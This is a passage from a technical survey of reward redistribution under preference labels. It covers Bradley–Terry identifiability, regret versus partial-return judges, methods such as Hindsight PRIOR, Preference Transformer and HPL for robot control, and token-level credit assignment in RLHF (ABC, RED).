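This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random one time in ten, so their model never gives either choice a probability below 5 percent.

One of their ablations compares the two losses. An oracle supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the network fitted these totals by squared error, which is return decomposition applied to clips. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, although a total contains more information than a choice. Christiano and colleagues think the rewards varied too much in size for regression to work well. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither loss was consistently better.

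### What a comparison leaves open

A label that compares two segments doesn't give the return of either one, so RUDDER's correction term has no target. A method can still make the step rewards add up to a segment's predicted score. By the theorem about equal returns, the best policy under that score then stays the best, even if the score is wrong.

The scale of the rewards is also uncertain, because it can be inferred only from the judge's inconsistency. If the judge picks A over B in 88 percent of repeated trials, the scores differ by 2. If the judge always picks A, any large difference fits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can hide the best action. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, so the gamble is slightly better on average. A judge who compares outcomes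 and never errs prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. The judge would give the same labels if the prize were 9, which would make the gamble worse than the safe action on average.

The label also doesn't reveal a constant added to every reward, because if both segments have L steps, adding c to each reward raises both scores by cL and leaves their difference unchanged. Like IRCR's bonus for long episodes, the constant matters only when episodes differ in length. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes it best never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero and removed variable-length episodes. They removed these episodes mainly because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task, but doing so also avoids this problem.

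Rewards for steps that occur in both segments cancel in S_A − S_B. In the four-step chest game, the agent takes the key and waits in both the successful episode and the near miss, so comparing the episodes gives no information about the reward for taking the key. Observed returns would at least constrain that reward, since the four rewards in the near miss would have to add up to zero.

A segment can also omit the decisive action. If it starts after the agent has taken the key, the judge may prefer it because the chest opens, but the model can credit only the steps in the segment. If the state doesn't show whether the agent holds the key, two segments that look the same to the model can receive opposite labels.

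*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data, for each of several kinds of data. In every case, the rewards for steps that can never occur also stay undetermined.

| Data | What the data cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the start |
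| Comparisons of whole episodes, with Bradley–Terry noise | Potential-based shaping, with any constant potential at the start |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Nothing further |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, without noise | At least the shaping in the second row and the scale |

With the right kind of noise, then, comparing whole episodes determines their returns up to a constant added to every return, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. As with exact returns, the division of each return among steps remains undetermined, so an additive model of the chest game can still put the reward on the chest or on the last wait.

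The third row looks even better, but it relies on comparisons between segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. People normally compare clips of equal length, which can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work. They also stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

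Real datasets are much smaller. Verma and Metcalf (2024) note in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that, with so little data, many reward functions give every preferred segment the higher sum. Their remedy is also a form of redistribution.

### RUDDER, Align-RUDDER and IRCR with preference labels

The papers that introduced these three methods tested them on returns or demonstrations, so this part is derivation, not a report of experiments.

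RUDDER rewards changes in a predicted return, so with preference labels it first needs a score to predict. A network can learn to output a score S for a whole segment by fitting the difference between the two segments' scores, S_A − S_B, to the labels. The reward for each step is then the change in the predicted score from one prefix to the next. If the last prediction equals S, the rewards add up to S without a correction.

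RUDDER trains its early predictions on the final return, but training such predictions directly on preference labels would distort them. Suppose the first segment's prefix leads to a final score of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the second segment has a score of 0. The judge prefers the first segment with probability 0.98 if it scores 4 and 0.5 if it scores 0, which averages 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that average corresponds to a lead of 1.05, although the expected lead is 2. It would be safer to fit the scorer to complete segments first, then train a second predictor by squared error to forecast the final score from each prefix.

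Align-RUDDER could align preferred segments instead of successful demonstrations. But a preferred segment can be merely the less bad of two failures, so the alignment profile should use only segments that beat strong alternatives. Clips of one or two seconds may be too short to contain several sub-goals. The method also scales its rewards by the demonstrations' average return, which comparisons don't provide, so it would need to use fitted scores instead.

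IRCR is the easiest to adapt. Its guidance reward for a step would become the average win rate of the episodes that contain the step, counting a tie as half a win. In the chest game, suppose a judge who never errs compares each episode with a random one from the same policy. A quarter of all episodes succeed, so a successful episode has a win rate of 0.875 and any other has 0.375. The guidance reward is then 0.625 for taking the key and, once the agent has the key, 0.875 for trying the chest and 0.375 for walking past it. Each figure is 0.375 plus half of IRCR's original reward, so the steps keep their order.

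That works because the game has only two possible returns. Suppose instead that action X always returns 1, while action Y returns 10 in four out of ten episodes and 0 in the rest. Y is better on average, with a mean return of 4. But a win by 9 points counts the same as a win by 1, and X wins six out of ten comparisons with Y, so X has the higher average win rate.

### Random subsets under the logistic loss

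Ren and colleagues mention preference-based reward modelling as a possible extension of randomized return decomposition (RRD) but leave it to future work. We can still work out what effect RRD's random subsets would have in that setting.

Suppose RRD estimates each segment's score from K of its steps, and let Z be the difference between the two estimates. On average, Z equals the full difference z = S_A − S_B. The logistic loss is convex, so its average over a range of values is at least as large as its value at their mean. The sampled loss is therefore still an upper bound on the full loss, as it was with squared error.

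The exact formula for the penalty does not survive, but for small variations in Z there is a good approximation:

average sampled loss ≈ full loss + ½ σ(z) σ(−z) × Var(Z)

If the two subsets are independent, Var(Z) is the sum of the sampling variances of the two scores, so uneven rewards in either segment increase the loss. With squared error, the factor in front of the variance is always 1. Here it depends on how confidently the model ranks the pair:

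| Score difference z | Probability of the higher score winning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.009 |

The pressure towards even rewards is therefore strongest on close pairs and weakens on confidently ranked ones, even if the ranking is wrong.

For example, suppose the preferred segment has predicted rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the other has only zeros. With K = 2, Z is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The sampled loss averages 0.410, compared with a full loss of 0.313. The gap of 0.097 is close to the approximation's 0.098. If the model instead predicted 0.25 for each step of the preferred segment, there would be no gap.

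The approximation fails when Z varies widely. Suppose the decisive reward is 6 instead of 1, so the model is almost certain of the ranking. The formula gives a penalty of 0.044, but half of the samples omit the decisive step and give Z = 0, so the actual gap is 0.344. Confidence reduces the penalty only if most subsets of steps support the ranking, which they don't when a single step determines it.

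Sampling would also save less computation than it does with returns, because a short clip has far fewer steps than a 1,000-step episode. The main reason to use it on short clips would be that it pushes the rewards to be more even, which may or may not suit the task.

### What the label measures

So far, the judge has compared the total reward earned in each segment. Knox and colleagues call this total the *partial return* and argue that people often judge segments by something else. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape reduces the second car's reward, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

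They propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t)

V*, Q* and A* are the state value, action value and advantage under an optimal policy. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is then σ(regret of B − regret of A).

The chest game shows the difference. Suppose that opening the chest earns 1 and nothing else earns anything.

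| Two-step segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the key, wait | 0 | 1 |
| With the key: try the chest, wait | 1 | 0 |
| With the key: walk on, wait | 0 | 1 |

A judge who compares segments by partial return is indifferent between taking the key and leaving it. From such labels, the additive model recovers the hidden step rewards, which give the key no credit. A judge who compares segments by regret prefers taking the key with probability 0.73, even though the segment ends before the chest appears. The same additive model then learns an advantage function, because the labels now depend on summed advantages.

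In a deterministic task, RUDDER's ideal reward at each step after the first is also an advantage, but for the agent's current policy. Regret uses the optimal policy, so the two agree only once the agent behaves optimally. In the chest game, if regret is the reward, an agent that acts at random and has just taken the key has an expected future reward of −0.5, because half the time it walks past the chest. Some reward is therefore still delayed, but the immediate reward already favours taking the key, which earns 0, over not taking it, which earns −1.

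### Evidence on how people judge

Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains or loses small amounts along the way. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57 percent, and partial return gave them 54 percent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

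More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's situation improved more, which partial return cannot explain. When training data were scarce, the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model, but with larger training sets both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random behaviour without that batch.

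The participants knew the rewards, and the game contained no chance events. In such a game, regret is equivalent to the *change in expected return*, which is the rewards in the segment plus the optimal value of its last state, minus the optimal value of its first state, so we can't tell from the delivery data which measure people use. The two measures differ when chance affects the outcome, because a lucky outcome increases the expected return but doesn't reduce regret. RUDDER's ideal reward also includes luck, so in random tasks it is closer to the change in expected return.

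Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge may not know the optimal policy. They assume instead that the judge adds up the rewards in the segment and estimates how well the policy being watched would do from there. A judge can therefore prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if their average distances from the goal are equal. Their method trains a policy directly from such labels, without a reward model. It worked best with segments of intermediate length. A longer segment reduces the weight of the judge's estimate of the future, but it also makes the method's estimates noisier.

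Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a similar account in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, where the estimate of the future reflects the judge's own beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the probability of a choice as σ of the difference between two such totals, where each total is the rewards so far plus the anticipated value of the last state. If a judge wrongly believes that the chest opens without a key, labels on early clips will give the key no credit. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer what the judge wants, whatever the judge believes, but it has to model these beliefs separately from the rewards.

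Comparing whole episodes avoids much of this dispute. If two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance events, regret and partial return give the same preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes for this reason, but acknowledges that shorter segments would make credit assignment easier.

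People's choices between segments may also depend on how the question is asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people each segment's partial return or regret, or trained them to work it out. Both methods moved people's choices towards the chosen measure, and changing only the question did so in some settings. Training people to judge partial return in one game also affected their choices in another, but training them to judge regret did not, perhaps because the longer lesson tired them.

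People trained to judge partial return gave labels that fit the partial-return model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly.

### When the wrong account is assumed

Most preference-based methods assume that people compare segments by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret instead, these methods learn an approximation of the optimal advantage and use it as a reward.

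With a perfect approximation, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all other actions have negative advantages, so an agent that maximizes the total has no reason to choose a worse action. The advantages also act as reward shaping. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning learned faster from the approximate advantages than from the true rewards. This may help explain why methods based on partial return work well even if people don't judge segments by partial return.

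Regret cannot be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues found that 1,400 artificial labels led to slightly better results on the robot tasks than the true reward did. Those labels compared segments by partial return, so a learned reward can be easier to learn from even when the labels don't reflect regret.

The trouble arises because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every advantage. Suppose all learned advantages in the corridor game are 0.1 too high. Opening the door should have an advantage of zero, as should any other step that wastes no opportunity, but each now gets a reward of 0.1. An agent that can wait without penalty then gets more reward by waiting than by finishing. If the advantages are 0.1 too low, each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, and the agent may end an episode too early.

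Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared an agent that maximized the sum of the learned advantages with one that chose the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the learned function rewarded going in circles.

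Letting segments continue after the episode ends, with a reward of zero for each extra step, partly fixes the problem. Comparisons can then show whether an ordinary step is worth more or less than zero. In the experiments, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero but did not make it zero.

The opposite mistake can be worse. Suppose people judge partial return, but the agent treats the learned rewards as advantages and always chooses the action with the highest one. In the chest game, taking the key and leaving it both earn zero, so the agent has no reason to take the key. An agent trained on the same labels to maximize total reward would learn to take it. So if we don't know what people judged, it is safer to keep planning for later rewards and to fix the constant as well as possible.

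## Redistribution inside preference-based reward learning for control

When preference labels are few, many ways of dividing a segment's score fit them equally well. Several methods for simulated robots choose among these divisions using additional information, such as a model of the environment, the events that follow an action, or an expert demonstration.

### Hindsight PRIOR

The method closest to return decomposition is Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR, which redistributes a predicted return because no return is observed. It assumes that people judging a clip attend mostly to the moments that sum up what happened. To find these moments, it trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The network is a Transformer, which bases each prediction on a weighted mixture of earlier steps. The weights in this mixture, called *attention weights*,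 serve as importance scores.

The program runs each labelled segment through the world model and records how much weight each step receives in the final prediction, averaged over the network's layers. Call this weight α_t. The reward model's predictions for the segment add up to a total Ĝ, and the target for step t is α_t Ĝ. Training then minimizes

preference loss + λ × mean of (r̂_t − α_t Ĝ)²

where the preference loss is the usual logistic one and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the targets.

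Suppose the reward model has put most of the reward for a successful episode of the chest game on the last wait, while the world model attends mainly to the key and the chest:

| | Take key | Wait | Try chest | Wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

The mean squared gap between predictions and targets is 0.54. Moving the predictions to the targets would close this gap without changing their total, so the model would still assign a probability of 0.88 to this episode being preferred over one with a score of 0.

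All targets within a segment have the same sign as its predicted return, so targets for the same state and action can conflict across segments. If a near miss has a predicted return of −1 and the same attention weights, the target for taking the key is −0.4. The reward model outputs one value for a given state and action, so the squared error pulls that value towards the average of 0.8 and −0.4, which is 0.2. Unlike these targets, RUDDER can reward taking the key and penalize walking past the chest in the same episode.

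The targets also depend on an additive constant in the reward, which comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine. Adding 0.5 to every reward in the table raises the total to 4 and doubles every target but does not change any comparison.

### Results and ablations

Verma and Metcalf used six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per method. A script provided the preference labels by choosing the segment with the higher total benchmark reward. Hindsight PRIOR and the methods it was compared with all built on PEBBLE, which alternates between collecting labels, updating a reward model and training a soft actor-critic agent.

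Each score compares an agent with one trained on the true reward and is averaged over all of training, so it measures learning speed as well as final performance.

| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The paper reports that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20 percent more reward on MetaWorld and 15 percent more on DeepMind Control. These figures match its gains over the average of the four competitors. Its gains over the best competitor are 18 and 7 percent. Hindsight PRIOR led on all six MetaWorld tasks, but SURF did better on one of the three locomotion tasks and PEBBLE was about level on another.

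Labels arrived on a fixed schedule, so an agent that learned faster also used fewer of them. On the door-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100 percent success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for competing methods. Verma and Metcalf report that it reached 80 percent success with as little as half the feedback.

One ablation replaced the attention weights with equal shares, which penalizes the variance of rewards within a segment, much as randomized return decomposition does. It worked about as well as plain PEBBLE, so spreading reward evenly doesn't alone explain Hindsight PRIOR's gain. Another ablation dropped redistribution and instead trained the reward model's internal representation to reflect how states lead to one another. This helped, but less than Hindsight PRIOR.

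A variant that rescaled the attention weights performed about as well as the original. Its formula limits the largest weight to about 2.7 times the smallest, so mildly uneven credit may be enough. With a very large λ, the agent learned nothing. This makes sense because the squared error constrains only how a total is divided, and a reward of zero everywhere makes that error zero.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Verma and Metcalf flipped 10, 20 or 40 percent of the judge's choices on a window-opening task. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20 percent of labels wrong it still beat PEBBLE trained on perfect labels. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and a script's occasional mistakes differ from those of a person who consistently overlooks something.

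### An earlier version on a small grid

Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, had tried a related idea on an 8-by-8 grid, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. They took importance scores from two networks, one that predicted a segment's last state from its earlier states and one that predicted the preference label from both segments. The label predictor was meant to handle cases where a segment is preferred only because the other contains a disaster, so the preferred segment's steps deserve little credit. Both networks used eight yes-or-no statements to represent the agent's position, such as whether it was at the left edge.

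With a scripted judge, 40 comparisons were enough to learn rewards that were negative everywhere and increased towards the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's rewards also increased towards the goal but were positive everywhere, so the agent could collect more reward by never reaching it. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the optimal policy.

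The 40-to-96 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. PEBBLE's problem was again the undetermined constant, and the new loss can't determine it, because its terms depend only on differences between rewards. The correct sign must have come from something else, perhaps the limits on the network's output. The runs with forced negative rewards are better evidence. On a distance measure that ignores the constant, the new method's rewards were 0.54 from the true ones and PEBBLE's were 0.82.

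### Is a predictive state an important one?

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that a state useful for predicting the future is also a state the judge cared about. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table and briefly bumps a person's hand. The contact is the reason the judge rejects the clip, but it barely changes the arm's path, so it helps little in predicting where the arm will be next.

If a clip has four steps, a predicted return of −2 and attention weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.35, the targets are −0.6, −0.6, −0.1 and −0.7. The contact at the third step gets the smallest penalty. The judge does not reject similar clips without a contact, and enough of those labels could correct the mistake, but the method is meant for cases where labels are scarce.

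A more basic problem is that, if the state is complete, the last state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. A world model could then ignore all earlier steps, and nearly all the credit would go to the last one. Verma and Metcalf found that their model did attend to earlier steps, although nothing in the prediction task requires this. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, it attended to the point where the character jumped off a platform, which looks sensible.

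The experiments can't settle the question, because the scripted judge adds up the rewards of all steps, weighting them equally. Shuffling the attention weights among the steps would have been a useful control, showing whether their placement matters. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave a comparison with human attention to future work.

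### Learning the weights from the labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, avoid this premise by learning the weights from the preference labels themselves. They score a segment as

S = Σ_t w_t r̂_t

where the reward r̂_t depends on the prefix up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The weights sum to 1. CoDeTr, the method of Tang and colleagues for delayed rewards, has nearly the same form.

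If a brief contact decided many of the labels, this model could learn to give that contact a large weight. In a maze where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back. The dependence on the prefix also helps with tasks where the current state doesn't contain enough information. With 300 labels, Kim and colleagues trained Hopper to do a double backflip. An additive model failed to teach this because the state doesn't record how many rotations the robot has completed.

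However, the agent trains on r̂_t without the weights. Suppose segment A has rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while every step of segment B has a reward of 0.5. A has the higher score, 0.7 against 0.5, but B has the higher total reward, 2 against 1. An agent that maximizes total reward could therefore choose B, even though the model predicts that people will prefer A. The theorem about equal returns doesn't apply here, because the rewards don't add up to the score.

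### Adding memory to the reward model

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats missing information as the main problem. In *multiple-instance learning*, a label belongs to a bag of items, and the learner has to work out what each item contributed. Here the bag is an episode, the items are its steps, and the label is a return rather than a preference.

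They compared an additive model with three LSTM networks on five tasks in which the state leaves out some information, such as whether the agent has collected a key. One LSTM predicts the return, and the change in its prediction at each step is used as the reward, as in RUDDER. The other two output a reward at each step and are trained so that these rewards add up to the return. The better of these two also passes the current state and action directly to the output layer, so its memory only has to store the past.

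On the key task, the squared errors were:

| Model | Error on the return | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, changes in prediction | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, summed rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, summed rewards and direct input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network that predicted returns best was thus nearly as bad at step rewards as the model with no memory. RUDDER also trains its early predictions, so this result doesn't count against it, but it does show why that extra training matters.

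Early and colleagues also gave the LSTM's memory to the agent as part of its state. Without it, an agent can't tell whether the treasure is worth visiting yet. Agents trained with the best network's rewards and memory did nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and hidden information, and did better on two tasks. A script produced all the labels. When the researchers swapped labels between episodes, the best network still did better than the additive model with correct labels until at least 30 percent were swapped, except on step rewards for one task.

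Kim and colleagues adapted this LSTM to preference labels and used it as a baseline. Their main comparison did not give the agent the LSTM's memory, so the baseline's poor results there are not a fair test of the full method.

### Conditioning on what happened next

A reward model learned from preferences can overvalue a bad decision that happened to turn out well. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a gamble that wins 10 percent of the time and is worse on average than a safe action. In the paper's small set of labelled comparisons, the gamble appears five times and is preferred three times. An additive model may then give the gamble itself a high reward.

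HPL lets the reward for a step depend on the next k steps of the segment. It computes the agent's reward by averaging over plausible futures, which it learns from a large set of unlabelled episodes. For example, if a gamble has a 10% chance of winning and earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

In 500 runs, HPL consistently gave the safe action a higher reward than the gamble, while the additive model gave the gamble the higher reward in almost half. Both models fitted every label. The additive model's mistake does not necessarily mislead an agent that plans ahead, because a large enough penalty in the losing state can outweigh the reward for gambling.

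The averaging preserves a segment's expected score for the policy that produced the unlabelled episodes, but a better policy would lead to different futures. For example, the average reward for taking a key would be too low if most of the recorded players never went on to the chest.

### Weights from an expert demonstration

Later work has confirmed that plain additive models often divide credit poorly. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the rewards learned by such a model were almost flat within a segment. They suggest that the logistic loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead. Strictly, the loss keeps separating them, but more weakly. At a score difference of 2, its gradient is still about a quarter of its value at zero. A simpler explanation is that small differences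 per step are enough to separate the segments, since an average difference of only 0.04 per step adds up to a score difference of 2 over 50 steps.

Their own method, SPW, gives a step more weight the closer it is to some step in an expert demonstration, then fits the weighted sum of rewards to the labels. They also tried their weights with Hindsight PRIOR's squared-error term. With 200 scripted labels, the success rates on three MetaWorld tasks were:

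| Task | Additive model | Squared-error redistribution | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23% | 37% | 75% |
| Handle-pull | 27% | 33% | 59% |
| Dial-turn | 44% | 38% | 48% |

The squared-error term helped on two tasks and hurt on one, perhaps because it conflicts with the preference loss. This result is evidence against Hindsight PRIOR's mechanism but not its choice of weights, which the test did not use.

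SPW can also fail, because it gives a low weight to any step that is far from every expert step. An expert never bumps the person's hand, so the contact gets a low weight even though it decided the label.

*PRIMT* (2025) uses synthetic trajectories and a causal auxiliary loss to improve credit assignment. Its learned rewards tracked task progress more closely than those of the earlier RL-VLM-F, which were noisy from step to step.

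### Limiting the damage from wrong step rewards

Another approach is to accept that the step rewards will be unreliable. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn only from recorded episodes. Such an agent can join the first half of one episode to the second half of another. This is often useful, but an overestimated reward for a single step can make the joined episode look better than any recorded one.

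The DTR method trains a Transformer to imitate recorded episodes with high predicted returns. It also trains a Q-function and gradually increases its influence on the policy, so the agent starts close to the recorded behaviour. To make flat rewards more distinct, DTR trains several reward models, normalizes each model's output and averages the results. With labels from crowdworkers, DTR averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.4 for the best previously published method. Keeping the Q-function's influence constant lowered the average to 79.6, and removing the normalization lowered it to 80.3.

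*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never uses the scores of individual steps to train the policy. The agent imitates whole segments, each weighted in proportion to exp(A/λ), where A is the segment's learned total advantage and λ here controls how strongly the best segments dominate. With λ = 1, a segment whose advantage is 2 points higher gets 7.4 times the weight. Every action within a segment gets the same weight, so credit is uniform, as in IRCR. *PAWS* reports consistent gains over earlier methods on manipulation and locomotion tasks, using preference labels generated by a script.

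### Scripted judges and people

Kim and colleagues trained the same models on labels from people and from a script that compares total rewards. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with an agent trained on the true reward for comparison.

| Judge | Reward model | Maze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Additive | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| People | LSTM | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| People | Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |
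| Script | Additive | 26 | 80 | 77 |
| Script | LSTM | 39 | 86 | 73 |
| Script | Preference Transformer | 50 | 80 | 78 |
| None | True reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |

On locomotion, Preference Transformer had no real advantage over the additive model with scripted labels but led it by 21 points with human labels. A benchmark with only scripted labels would have missed this difference and favoured the additive model, because scripted preferences follow exactly the rule that model assumes.

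The script and the people often disagreed. In one pair of clips, the script selected a robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back. In another, it did not account for the fact that a walking robot was about to fall. The people were the paper's own authors, and their written instructions were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. The labels therefore show that a judge can give a brief event more weight than the total reward, but not how often untrained people would do so.

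The size of Preference Transformer's lead is also uncertain. In the HPL paper's reimplementation of both models, with the same human labels, the additive model averaged 78 on locomotion and Preference Transformer 81, so the lead shrank from 21 points to 3. HPL averaged 90. The paper also reports that details such as reward normalization can matter a great deal. Tu and colleagues, also using human labels, found additive-style networks more stable than Transformers as reward models.

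With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW closed a box in 56 percent of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70 percent, compared with 19 and 39 percent for Preference Transformer. SPW also had an expert demonstration, which Preference Transformer did not.

Even when people provide the labels, most of these studies score the finished agent on the benchmark's own reward or success rate. A method that learned that people dislike an awkward gait would get no credit for avoiding one. The locomotion datasets are a particularly weak test, because earlier work found that agents can score well on them even with incorrect rewards. Kim and colleagues, however, compared finished agents directly in the maze. The authors again served as judges, watching pairs of runs without knowing which agent had produced them, and they preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer.

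## Redistribution of preference-trained scores over language model outputs

Developers also use preference labels to train language models, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra output for a score, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It then scores new answers from the language model being trained, while an algorithm such as PPO adjusts that model so its answers score higher.

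A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Only the finished answer gets a score, so an answer of 300 tokens is an episode of 300 steps with one reward at the end. PPO usually also applies a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model, but that penalty doesn't measure which tokens people would like.

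Text is simpler than robotics in that adding a given token always leads to the same next state, so RUDDER's ideal reward does not include the effects of random state transitions.

### Sharing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's attention. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the last layer's attention weights at the point where the model computes its score, averages them over the layer's heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer. A token with weight 0.1 in an answer that scores 2 receives 0.2. The reward model has already computed these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

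Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in an answer get rewards of the same sign. A rude sentence in an otherwise good answer still gets a positive reward, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged because it is potential-based shaping. But the classic shaping theorem does not apply, because their potential at each token contains the final score, which depends on tokens the model has not written yet. The theorem about equal returns does apply, as long as the tokens' shares of the score replace the original reward. If ABC adds the shares to the original reward instead, the total doubles and the penalty for drifting from the reference model counts for half as much by comparison. In practice, they use a weighted average of the two rewards, which leaves the total unchanged.

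The experiments compared ABC with ordinary RLHF and with splitting the reward equally among all tokens. The table gives the average reward over training, so it measures learning speed as well as final quality.

| Task | Language model | RLHF | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
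| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary RLHF's best level in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the confidence intervals overlap. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred ABC's answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69 percent of the time, but splitting the score equally among tokens accounts by itself for about six sevenths of the gain in reward. Giving some reward at every token may therefore matter more in dialogue than giving it to the right tokens. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary RLHF became unstable, while the equal split and ABC stayed stable.

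### Paying each token the change in score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use RUDDER's difference rule without training a new predictor. They run the existing reward model on every prefix of the answer and pay each token the change in score:

r_t = R(x, y_0 … y_t) − R(x, y_0 … y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt and y_0, y_1 and so on are the tokens.

Suppose the prompt is "Is a whale a fish?" and the answer is "No, whales are mammals." The reward model gives the prompt alone a score of 0.3. All scores and attention weights in this example are invented, and the table below treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

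| | No | whales | are | mammals | End of answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the prefix | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | |
| RED reward | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ABC reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In RED's total, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

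(1.1 − 0.3) + (1.0 − 1.1) + (1.0 − 1.0) + (1.8 − 1.0) + (2.0 − 1.8) = 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7

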